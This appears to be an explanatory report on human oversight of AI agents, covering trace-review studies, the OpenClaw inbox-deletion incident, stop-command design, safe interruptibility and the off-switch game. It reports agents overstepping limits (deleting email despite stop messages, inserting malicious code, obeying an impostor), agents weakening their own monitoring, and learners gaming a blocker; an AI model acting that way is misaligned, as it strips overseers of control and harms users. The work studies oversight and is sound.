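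Three seconds was enough for 55 of the 76 drivers to avoid the object. Of the 21 who hit it, a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked. Making drivers hold the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to what the drivers expected. Afterwards, 95% of the drivers who had crashed said they had expected the car to act, and 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act themselves. All 21 reported high trust that the automation would handle the situation, while none of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed.

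High-trust and low-trust drivers both typically first reacted to the object about 7.5 seconds before reaching it. But the high-trust drivers began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expected the car to steer let the object loom larger before they acted. This would make the mistake very hard to correct in time, because drivers can tell that the car won't steer only from the fact that it hasn't steered yet.

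The explanation has weak points. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so crashing may have affected their answers. Inattention earlier in the drive may also have contributed, since 70% of those who crashed had spent relatively little of the half-hour looking at the road ahead. The study also didn't compare supervised automation with ordinary driving, but a later simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, did. Drivers who supervised automation responded to hazards significantly later than drivers in manual control. The researchers found only one isolated difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, and they suspect it arose by chance.

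### Failing to see a fault and hesitating to act on it

An overseer who lets a fault through may have been unable to tell it from normal operation, or may have suspected it and held back. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of work on radar, separates these two explanations with two measurements. The hit rate is the share of faulty actions that the overseer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions that they stop by mistake. Together they give a measure of how well the overseer can tell the two apart:

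d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z is the inverse of the Φ in the time model. It gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a given share of the area under the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.02) is −2.05. An overseer who only guesses has a d′ of 0.

Suppose two overseers each review 100 faulty actions and 100 sound ones, and both stop 50 of the faulty ones. Anna also stops 2 sound actions, which gives her a d′ of 0 − (−2.05), or 2.05. Ben stops 40 sound actions, so his d′ is 0 − (−0.25), or 0.25. Anna can tell faulty actions from sound ones but intervenes only when she is nearly certain. If she were willing to stop 15 sound actions, she would catch about 84 of the faulty ones. Ben would have to stop about 77 sound actions to catch as many. Encouraging Anna to intervene more often would help a great deal, but Ben needs better information.

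Nobody can calculate d′ for the drivers on the test track, because each met only one obstacle and had no comparable chance to raise a false alarm. Their answers suggest that many failed to understand the situation, and the timing suggests that those who trusted the car also waited for stronger evidence.

### Reading an agent's trace

People who oversee AI agents usually judge them from a trace, a record of the agent's plan, actions and stated reasons, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in such traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent browses the web and runs code while the user follows along.

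In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed this, though the browser showed two.

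The second study tested shorter summaries of finished tasks. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is tentative. Participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. With a flowchart, people can easily see that the agent visited a sensible website but have trouble seeing that it misread the page.

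For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace and compared this display with the original. Each participant judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser freely. Overall accuracy was 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one, a difference the researchers do not consider meaningful. Judging by the published percentages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They found errors faster with the new one, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271.

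The participants also rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7:

| Judgment | Average confidence, original display | Average confidence, new display |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Rejected a right answer | 1.50 (two cases) | No cases |

With the original display, participants were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a doubtful reviewer had some reason to check again. With the new display, that difference disappeared. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements were the cause. The researchers had added the ticks by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. The samples are small, and the estimate of how much confidence rose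 is very uncertain.

With the original display, participants caught 54% of wrong answers and rejected 8% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. They could tell good answers from bad ones fairly well, but they leaned towards accepting. That tendency makes more sense outside the laboratory, where far fewer than half of an agent's actions may be wrong. If 1 action in 100 were faulty, reviewers with the same rates would stop about 15 sound actions for every faulty one. Most people would soon become more reluctant to stop anything and then miss more faults.

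These participants did not have to act in time to prevent harm, and they knew their job was to judge the answer. Several said they would put in less effort in everyday life. More capable agents make fewer mistakes than the ones in these studies, but that does not make the remaining mistakes easier to spot.

### A right answer by the wrong method

A correct result can also hide a fault. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task used video of fruit flies under a small light. The agent had to compare the flies' speeds with the light on and off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group.

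The agent's figures fell within the accepted range, so it passed. The scientists discovered only when they reviewed its method that it had used a single fly to represent all the flies. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have produced a false finding. Someone who checked only the output, however carefully, could not have caught the shortcut.

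Passi and Singh call the underlying problem the goal-plan-execution gap. The user states a goal, and the agent turns it into a plan, then carries out the plan with software tools. The agent can misread the goal or depart from a good plan. In the fly task, the goal was appropriate and the fault was in the execution, which also takes the longest to check. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

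Passi and Singh divide effective oversight of agents into four components. Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail. Observation means being able to see and interpret what it does, including its intermediate steps and assumptions. Control means being able to direct its work, for example by restricting its tools or data. Intervention means stepping in soon enough to pause, redirect, undo or shut down the work. They argue that intervention depends on the other three.

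Knowledge and observation together cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, but problems with each need different remedies. The drivers on the test track could see the obstacle but had the wrong idea of what their car would do. Training might have helped them, though the classroom sessions were not enough for all of them. The biologists knew how to average data from flies, but they needed a usable record because the output file did not show what the agent had done. Passi and Singh found that builders of the agent systems they observed put most emphasis on intervention, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a clear account of the agent's work.

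The evidence is a small number of closely observed cases, so it can't show how often agents take such shortcuts. It does show that neither a correct answer nor an expert reviewer is enough if the reviewer looks only at the answer.

### Harm spread over many harmless actions

Some faults don't appear in any single action. Suppose the agent that handles the research-group leader's correspondence declines 60% of meeting requests from junior researchers and 50% from senior ones, when she would want it to treat both groups alike. Each refusal is polite and easy to defend, because her diary is full. She could read and approve every one in good conscience. She would have to count the refusals in each group to see the problem, and she would need about 200 requests from each before the expected gap was even twice the size of ordinary chance variation.

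Knight Capital's losses built up in a similar way, through small orders that were dangerous only in total. Requiring approval for each action can make such a pattern harder to see, because the overseer judges each action separately. A weekly audit is much better suited to finding the pattern, but by then the agent has already sent a week's refusals.

An early mistake can also spread through steps that are individually correct. Passi and Singh give the example of an agent that moves data between two programming languages, one of which numbers video frames from zero and the other from one. If the agent doesn't adjust for this, every label in the analysis is one frame away from the movement it describes. The code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. Someone who started watching after the transfer could check every later step and find nothing wrong. Passi and Singh point out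 that small early failures can compound until they are difficult or impossible to reverse, so it is often best to catch them early, when they look least important.

### Losing the practice that intervention needs

An overseer's understanding may also decline over time. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to take over in an emergency, but an operator who has mostly watched for years has had little chance to maintain the necessary skills. Taking over also demands more skill than the routine work did, because the process is behaving abnormally. Bainbridge noted that the first generation of supervisors had learned by running their plants by hand, and that their successors would not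 have that experience.

An operator may be watching every dial and still not know what to do, which is a different problem from boredom. This problem gets worse as the automation improves, because better automation fails less often and so gives the operator less practice.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Part of its case rests on studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker skills, less critical thinking and overreliance on its output. The paper also cites research which found that experienced developers supervising coding agents tended to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another cited study, which the paper describes as initial evidence, found reduced brain connectivity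 in people who wrote essays with a language model.

Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work. It makes the central claim plausible, but writing an essay with help is different from supervising an agent, and a change in brain connectivity is only indirect evidence that someone would miss a fault. A direct test would measure how well the same people catch an agent's faults before and after months of supervising it. Mitchell and colleagues call for empirical research on how these abilities decline in different settings.

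They also describe what they call a potential feedback loop. Suppose a company treats user approval as a sign of success when it trains its agents. Tired or unpractised overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, so training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make problems harder to notice, so approval becomes an even less reliable sign of success. Each step is plausible, and no one needs to intend the result. But the loop is conjecture, and how far it applies depends on how much a company relies on user approval in training and whether it checks those approvals against anything else.

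Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often while keeping track of a long plan. They also point to the growing number of users who report difficulty staying engaged. The first reply is fair, since the two tasks make different demands. The second is weaker, because users' reports of how engaged they feel don't measure whether they can still find a fault. The size of the effect is still unknown.

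A fairly obvious remedy for lost practice is more practice, which nuclear plants already provide by putting crews through emergencies in a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers of agents regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. An employer could then measure the overseer's hit rate, which years of uneventful supervision cannot provide. The employer would also have to count how often the overseer stops sound work, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

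### When attentive people do catch the failure

People often succeed. Nearly three-quarters of the drivers on the test track avoided the obstacle, the biologists found their agent's shortcut, and the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last flight dealt with the same false readings that the next crew could not handle. In July 2026, an AI agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer recognised the code and refused to approve it, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

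The maintainer's success is good evidence against the idea that people can no longer understand what capable agents do, but the conditions were favourable. Maintainers of public projects know their own software and have reason to be suspicious because they review code from strangers. Nothing could go ahead without the maintainer's approval either, so there was no time limit. The drivers had none of these advantages. They had come to trust the machine over the previous half hour, and it would carry on unless they acted.

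AISI's staff were in a weaker position than the maintainer. They had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran, and their security team learned of the problem afterwards, from unusual data traffic. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it concluded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

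Suspicion helped the maintainer, and low trust went with safe driving on the test track, but neither case shows what would be lost if overseers simply trusted less. The low-trust drivers might have braked for many harmless things on a longer drive. A maintainer who refused every contribution from strangers would also have stopped the malicious code, but the project would have lost their useful contributions.

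## Stop commands that do not reach the system

An overseer can see a failure, understand it and order the system to stop in time, yet the system may keep running. The overseer then lacks causal power, just as they would with a broken stop button. With AI agents, this can happen even when the stop function works, because the overseer's words may never trigger it.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Hers ran on a Mac mini, and she could message it from her phone.

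The OpenClaw agent had sorted a small "toy" inbox for weeks without trouble before Meta's AI alignment director gave it her real one. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she asked it to check this inbox too. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and a screenshot on his blog.

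The agent started deleting anyway. In the screenshot, a note on one of its commands describes trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini and "killed all the processes on the host", according to her message in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

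Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces older text with a summary. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and she said the agent lost her original instruction as a result. If a summary keeps "sort this inbox" but drops "don't action until I tell you to", the agent can go ahead without waiting for approval.

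This is her own account, and she didn't think it was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's settings files, but might have missed one. When she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered being told to wait, it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That answer is weak evidence against the compaction explanation. Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the model could have given the same answer whether or not the summary had kept the original.

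She called the episode a rookie mistake and said that weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. The toy inbox had evidently never triggered a compaction that lost her condition, so more successful runs on it would not have exposed the problem. Because those runs went well, she also had no occasion to find out whether she could stop the agent.

### Why the messages did nothing

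An agent like OpenClaw consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The program passes messages to the model and carries out the commands the model writes. It also checks incoming messages for a request to stop and can act on one without involving the model.

In February that check recognised only "/stop" and six single words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt), and only if the word was the entire message, so it did not recognise "STOP OPENCLAW". OpenClaw's developers changed the check after the incident, and their code change, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, also contains the old version. PC Gamer reported that someone replied to Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked, which is consistent with the old code.

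Her messages therefore went through as conversation. How they were handled depends on her copy's settings, which she didn't describe. An OpenClaw user's undated notes, *streaming and queue mode*, describe a default under which anything sent during a run waited until the run had finished. With that setting, the model would not have received any of her objections while it was deleting. OpenClaw's *Command queue*, part of the current documentation, describes a better default, in which the program passes a new message to the model during the run, after any commands already running have finished and before the model's next decision. The model then has to interpret the message along with the rest of its context, and whether the agent stops depends on what the model generates next.

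The same was true of her original condition, "Don't action until I tell you to." This chat instruction was worded like a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but no part of the software blocked deletions she hadn't approved. Her gate and her switch both relied on the model receiving, retaining and following a sentence. After the incident, the agent told her it had saved her rule to its memory file. Text in that file survives compaction, but the model still has to interpret it.

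OpenClaw (2026) released a new version within two days of her post. It recognises many more stop phrases, in several languages and with exclamation marks, and the list now includes three of Yue's four messages (the fourth was her question). The release notes don't mention her. The developers evidently found it hard to decide where the list should end, since the first code change included a test that "do not do that" would *not* stop the agent, but the release made it a stop phrase. No list will cover everything a frightened person might type, and every added phrase catches more emergencies but also interrupts more people who were only correcting a detail.

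### When the software accepts the command

Even a stop command that the program recognises may not stop the action. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks, the toolkits from which developers build agents. The test programs contained no language model, so any failure had to come from the framework. Khan recorded when an action took effect relative to a pause, a rejection, a cancellation or a time limit. In the cancellation tests, a framework failed if the action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

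Stop commands often failed to reach the running tool. Many tools run in a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. When a user cancels, the framework may stop waiting for the thread without stopping it, so an email, for example, can go out after the screen says "cancelled". Time limits had similar problems. Some setups reported that time had run out, but the action still took effect later. One framework kept the user waiting past the deadline and then let the action go through. Another refused from the start to put a time limit on a tool it couldn't cancel, which avoided misleading users, and the other frameworks could have done the same.

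Khan wrote these minimal programs to find out whether the failures exist, so the results don't show how often they happen in everyday use. Khan also found cancellation failures among 13 publicly reported incidents. The proposed fix is a small separate program that must approve every action before it takes effect, and that approves nothing more from a run once someone has cancelled that run. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond per action. It can only block actions that pass through it, so the guarantee doesn't cover any route a developer leaves around it.

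The ways of stopping an agent differ mainly in what has to work for them to succeed:

| Way of stopping | What carries it out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary message | The model, when it receives the message | The message waits in a queue, or the model misinterprets it |
| A recognised stop command | The program around the model | The wording doesn't match, or a tool is already running |
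| Killing the processes | The computer's operating system | The overseer can't reach the computer, or the work has moved to another one |
| Revoking access | The service the agent is using, such as an email provider | The action needs no access rights, or the service has already accepted it |

Yue started with the first method in this table and ended with the third, which required her to be near the machine. The fourth, withdrawing the agent's access to her email account, might have been quicker. She could have done it from her phone, and the agent's delete commands would have started to fail.

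### What a factory stop button guarantees

Makers of industrial machinery settled most of these questions long ago. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the stop be available at all times, and that it override all other functions in every operating mode. The machine must stay stopped until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart it.

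The standard also requires a design that lets people decide whether to press the button without having to consider what will happen as a result. Yue's first message asked the agent to explain itself, which is a natural thing to do and delayed her by about a minute. Many commenters thought she should have known the right word. A machinery designer could hardly blame the user that way, because the standard requires a single action to be enough.

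Engineers distinguish three categories of stop, which Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* attributes to a companion standard on electrical equipment. Agents have no official equivalents, but the nearest ones are fairly clear:

| Category | What the machine does | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | Kill the processes and revoke access at once |
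| 1 | Comes to a controlled halt, then loses power | Finish the current step safely, then kill and revoke |
| 2 | Comes to a controlled halt with the power still on | Pause, with all access intact |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 is fine for clearing a jam but not for an emergency, because the machine could move again. Similarly, a pause button is useful when an overseer wants to ask a question, but it is a poor emergency control for an agent that still has access to an email account.

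Category 0 isn't always the safer choice. If an agent is moving records from one database to another, killing it halfway may leave some records in both places and some in neither. A controlled stop avoids this, but it relies for a few more seconds on software that may be causing the problem. A designer could give the agent those seconds and have a separate program cut it off when they run out.

Anyone standing near a factory machine should be able to stop it, but an agent receives its commands over a network, where physical presence can't show who is entitled to stop it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, and it also deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. An agent's stop function therefore needs to check who is asking, but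 each check can delay the real owner in an emergency. One reasonable compromise is to make the agent easy to stop but hard to restart, and to prevent a stop command from triggering any other action.

### What a full stop has to cover

ISO expects an emergency stop to cover the whole machine unless there is a good reason to divide it. An agent's boundaries are harder to define. If the research-group leader sees her correspondence agent sending rude refusals and tells it to stop, she needs to halt more than the refusal it is sending at that moment.

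An ordinary stop command may not reach all of the current work. OpenClaw's stop phrases end the current run, but *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* gives separate instructions for background processes that the agent has launched. It tells the user to ask the agent to run a kill command, which makes the stop depend on the agent again.

More refusals may be waiting in a queue, and if the program ends only the current task, the next one may begin. In February, the person who told Yue about the plain "stop" added that she should repeat it if several tasks were queued. OpenClaw now cancels queued work before active work so that no new tasks start while the session is being stopped.

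The agent may also have handed part of the job to sub-agents, which are other agents it starts and directs. OpenClaw's "/stop" also stops the sub-agents started from that session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one key combination to cancel what the agent is currently generating and another, pressed twice within three seconds, to kill the sub-agents running in the background. Separate controls are useful because a user who interrupts a reply may want the background work to continue. But someone who knows only the first combination could see the main agent stop and assume that the sub-agents had stopped too.

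Scheduled jobs are easy to forget because nothing is running when the overseer looks. If the agent answers mail at seven every morning, stopping it at noon won't prevent tomorrow's refusals. Closing the program may not help either. When Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, its general-purpose agent, in February 2026, Willison noted that a task missed while the app was closed would run automatically once the user reopened it. Most people want that for a morning report, but not after an emergency. OpenClaw's current documentation makes a useful distinction between work interrupted by an orderly restart, which resumes afterwards, and work that a user has explicitly stopped, which does not.

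The last measure is to revoke the agent's access tokens, the digital keys that let it into her mail and calendar. A copy of the agent that survives all the other measures can do little to her inbox without one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a "legal kill switch" that revokes the agent's authority and, with it, every credential derived from it, including those passed down to sub-agents. This is the most thorough of the measures, but it works only if someone has kept track of which keys came from which. If the agent copied her password into a sub-agent's instructions, revoking the agent's own token would not disable that password.

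Some of this already exists in products. According to the same paper, NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in an isolated environment, issues new credentials whenever that environment restarts, which invalidates the old ones. NVIDIA also states that Sentry, its hardware design for monitoring agents from outside the computer they run on, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. The first response is automated here because no human could react that fast.

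### What guidance asks for and what products document

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* recommended that users should always be able to trigger an orderly shutdown of an agent. They should be able to halt one kind of action, for instance by withdrawing the agent's financial credentials, or stop the agent entirely. The advice is still sound, although most people had not yet used an agent when the paper was published.

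*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had no documented stop option even though they act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the one from Browser Use, gave users no easy way to intervene between sending a request and receiving the result.

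On some business platforms, people can only stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. An employee who suspects that one agent in fifty is misbehaving has to halt the other forty-nine as well, so they will probably delay until they are sure. ISO allows separate stop buttons for separate sections of a plant partly because stopping everything can disrupt production unnecessarily.

Staufer and colleagues worked from documents and did not test the agents, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments, so the survey probably misses some agents that do have a stop. It probably also makes stopping an agent look more reliable than it is, because a documented stop may not work in practice. OpenClaw, which wasn't in the survey, had stop words in its documentation when Yue was typing other words into her phone.

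An easy test would show whether a stop command works on a particular agent. The overseer gives the agent a long, harmless task with a few sub-agents and a scheduled job, then sends a stop command from their usual location and counts the actions that still happen afterwards. Yue could have run this test on her toy inbox.

Such a test shows that the stop works today, on an agent that hasn't interfered with it. *The Law of Stop* argues that a stop must therefore rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around, and that if engineers can't build a reliable stop inside the agent, no law can create one. A short list of stop words is enough to explain why Yue's agent kept going, and nothing in the case suggests that it was trying to avoid being switched off. But agents do sometimes tamper with the controls around them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents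 had weakened their own monitoring.

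## Interrupting a system that learns or plans

A system that learns may behave differently after someone stops it, and a system that plans may take into account the possibility that someone will stop it. Either can weaken the overseer's causal power, even if engineers have built the stop function well. The classic oversight models could treat each intervention as a separate event with no effect on the next because they were developed around machines like lathes, which run the same way no matter how often their operators stop them.

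### Blocking a learner's mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more. It learns partly by making mistakes, which is a problem when even one mistake would be unacceptable. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a watching human could prevent every serious mistake while programs learned to play three Atari games.

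The researchers defined one catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A researcher watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the program chose a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one and the program received a penalty. The team then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the researcher's decisions, and it took over the oversight for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. These conditions favoured the human, who had enough time and could avert any catastrophe at the last moment.

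Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped a program that the team had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But the blocking had to continue indefinitely, because when the team penalised catastrophes without blocking them, the programs kept causing a few. In Pong, this happened because the programs forgot what they had learned. Even after a program had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten.

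Oversight worked less well in Road Runner, where dying at the right moment makes the player repeat part of the first level. Points are easier to earn there, so programs tend to learn to die on purpose. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another, running to the top right corner of the screen and waiting for the Coyote. This presumably looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training examples. The death rate climbed almost to the level of a program with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths by a factor of 20 but did not eliminate them.

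The program tried many actions at random, and training reinforced any death that increased its reward and that the Blocker failed to prevent. In effect, it was searching for the Blocker's blind spots, and it could do so without any information that the Blocker existed. A human overseer would presumably face the same pressure from any learner that gets more reward by doing what the overseer forbids.

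The team also estimated how much watching harder tasks would take:

human time = time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed as examples

In Pong this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. But once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once every 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days of watching around the clock, or more than a year of eight-hour working days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall off, the estimate was at least a year. As a program gets safer, a person must watch more harmless frames to collect each useful example.

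Robotics researchers still train machines by having humans take over, and some are trying to reduce the human labour this requires. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a learned program to time interventions and keeps the human as a backup. It also describes an earlier method, RLIF, that counts the start of a human intervention as a negative reward. A robot can avoid that penalty by working well, but also by doing bad work that the human does not notice.

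### How interruptions bias what a system learns

Interruptions can distort learning even when nobody attaches a penalty to them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down outside and bring it in, so it receives no reward. A trip outside therefore yields 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. It learns this without any wish to survive or hostility toward its operator.

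Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every step they adjust the relevant entry:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the next action − old estimate)

Here α sets how fast the robot learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives later rewards. The algorithms differ only in the "next action" they use: Sarsa uses the one the robot takes next, while Q-learning uses the best one available, whatever the robot then does. Suppose the robot goes outside and the operator's button forces it to stop. Sarsa uses the value of stopping, so over many trips its estimate for going outside falls towards 0.5. Q-learning uses the value of carrying the box, so its estimate stays near 1. Engineers call Q-learning "off-policy"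 because it can learn the value of one way of behaving while the robot follows another.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it chooses as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. After an interruption, the modified version updates its table with an action it would have chosen itself instead of the one it was forced to take.

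In the proof, an interruption overrides the robot's choice of action. If the operator instead let the robot pick up a box and then took it away, Q-learning would also learn the bias, because carrying boxes outdoors would actually yield little reward.

The proof also requires the button to fail sometimes. If the operator stopped the robot every time it rained, the robot could never learn what carrying a box in the rain is worth. So the probability that a press takes effect has to start below 1 and approach 1 only gradually. In one schedule that satisfies the proof's conditions, a press fails with probability c/log(t) after t steps. With c set to 1, that is still about 7% after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows learning. No factory inspector would accept an emergency stop that sometimes fails by design, although a designer could keep a separate, fully reliable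 one for real emergencies and give up the guarantee in those cases.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) also points out that the guarantee covers only particular algorithms, and that it describes what a system eventually learns, not how a deployed system behaves along the way. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the guarantee extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of through a table of values. Developers mostly use such methods to train language-model agents. Another practical problem is that a robot that never expects an interruption will not prepare for one. If the operator shuts it down every night at two o'clock, it should first finish moving what it is carrying. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need a completely different solution.

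### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility makes a learner ignore interruptions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) took nearly the opposite approach in *The Off-Switch Game* and designed a system that treats interruptions as information.

A planning system with a fixed goal usually has a reason to keep running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". "The Off-Switch Game" addresses this problem with a model of a robot that is built to maximise what a human values but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

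Suppose the robot gives its action a probability of 0.6 of being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 of being worth −20. Acting at once is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who never makes mistakes, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is the best option because the human knows something the robot doesn't.

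Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability e. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e

This beats switching off only if e is below 3/7, or about 43%. For a robot that puts the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, acting at once is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e, so deferring pays only if e is below 2/11. The same sums for other beliefs show the pattern:

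| Probability the robot gives to a good outcome | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring pays if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% of the time |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% of the time |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% of the time |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never better than acting |

The more confident the robot is, the less reason it has to defer to a fallible overseer. A more confident robot also fails more dangerously. When it no longer benefits from deferring, the robot in the top row switches itself off, while the others go ahead without asking.

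The probabilities in the table are the robot's beliefs, and they may be wrong. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6, and the overseer errs a quarter of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 7 and deferring 6.25, so it acts without her. At the true probability, acting is worth −2 and deferring 2.5, so the robot's overconfidence leads it to bypass an overseer who would have helped.

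A single error rate is a simplification. In the study described earlier, the people who read agents' traces rejected 8% of right answers and accepted 46% of wrong ones. With those error rates, the robot in the second row would value deferring at 7.36, only just above acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake, and it too gives a confident robot less reason to defer to an unreliable human. They accept that this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

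One response is to build robots that are always very unsure of themselves. But a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants is less valuable to its owner, because it keeps asking about things it could have worked out. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds that a useful robot's uncertainty must be finely balanced, since a robot that is too uncertain always waits and becomes inefficient.

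### Objections to the game, and some replies

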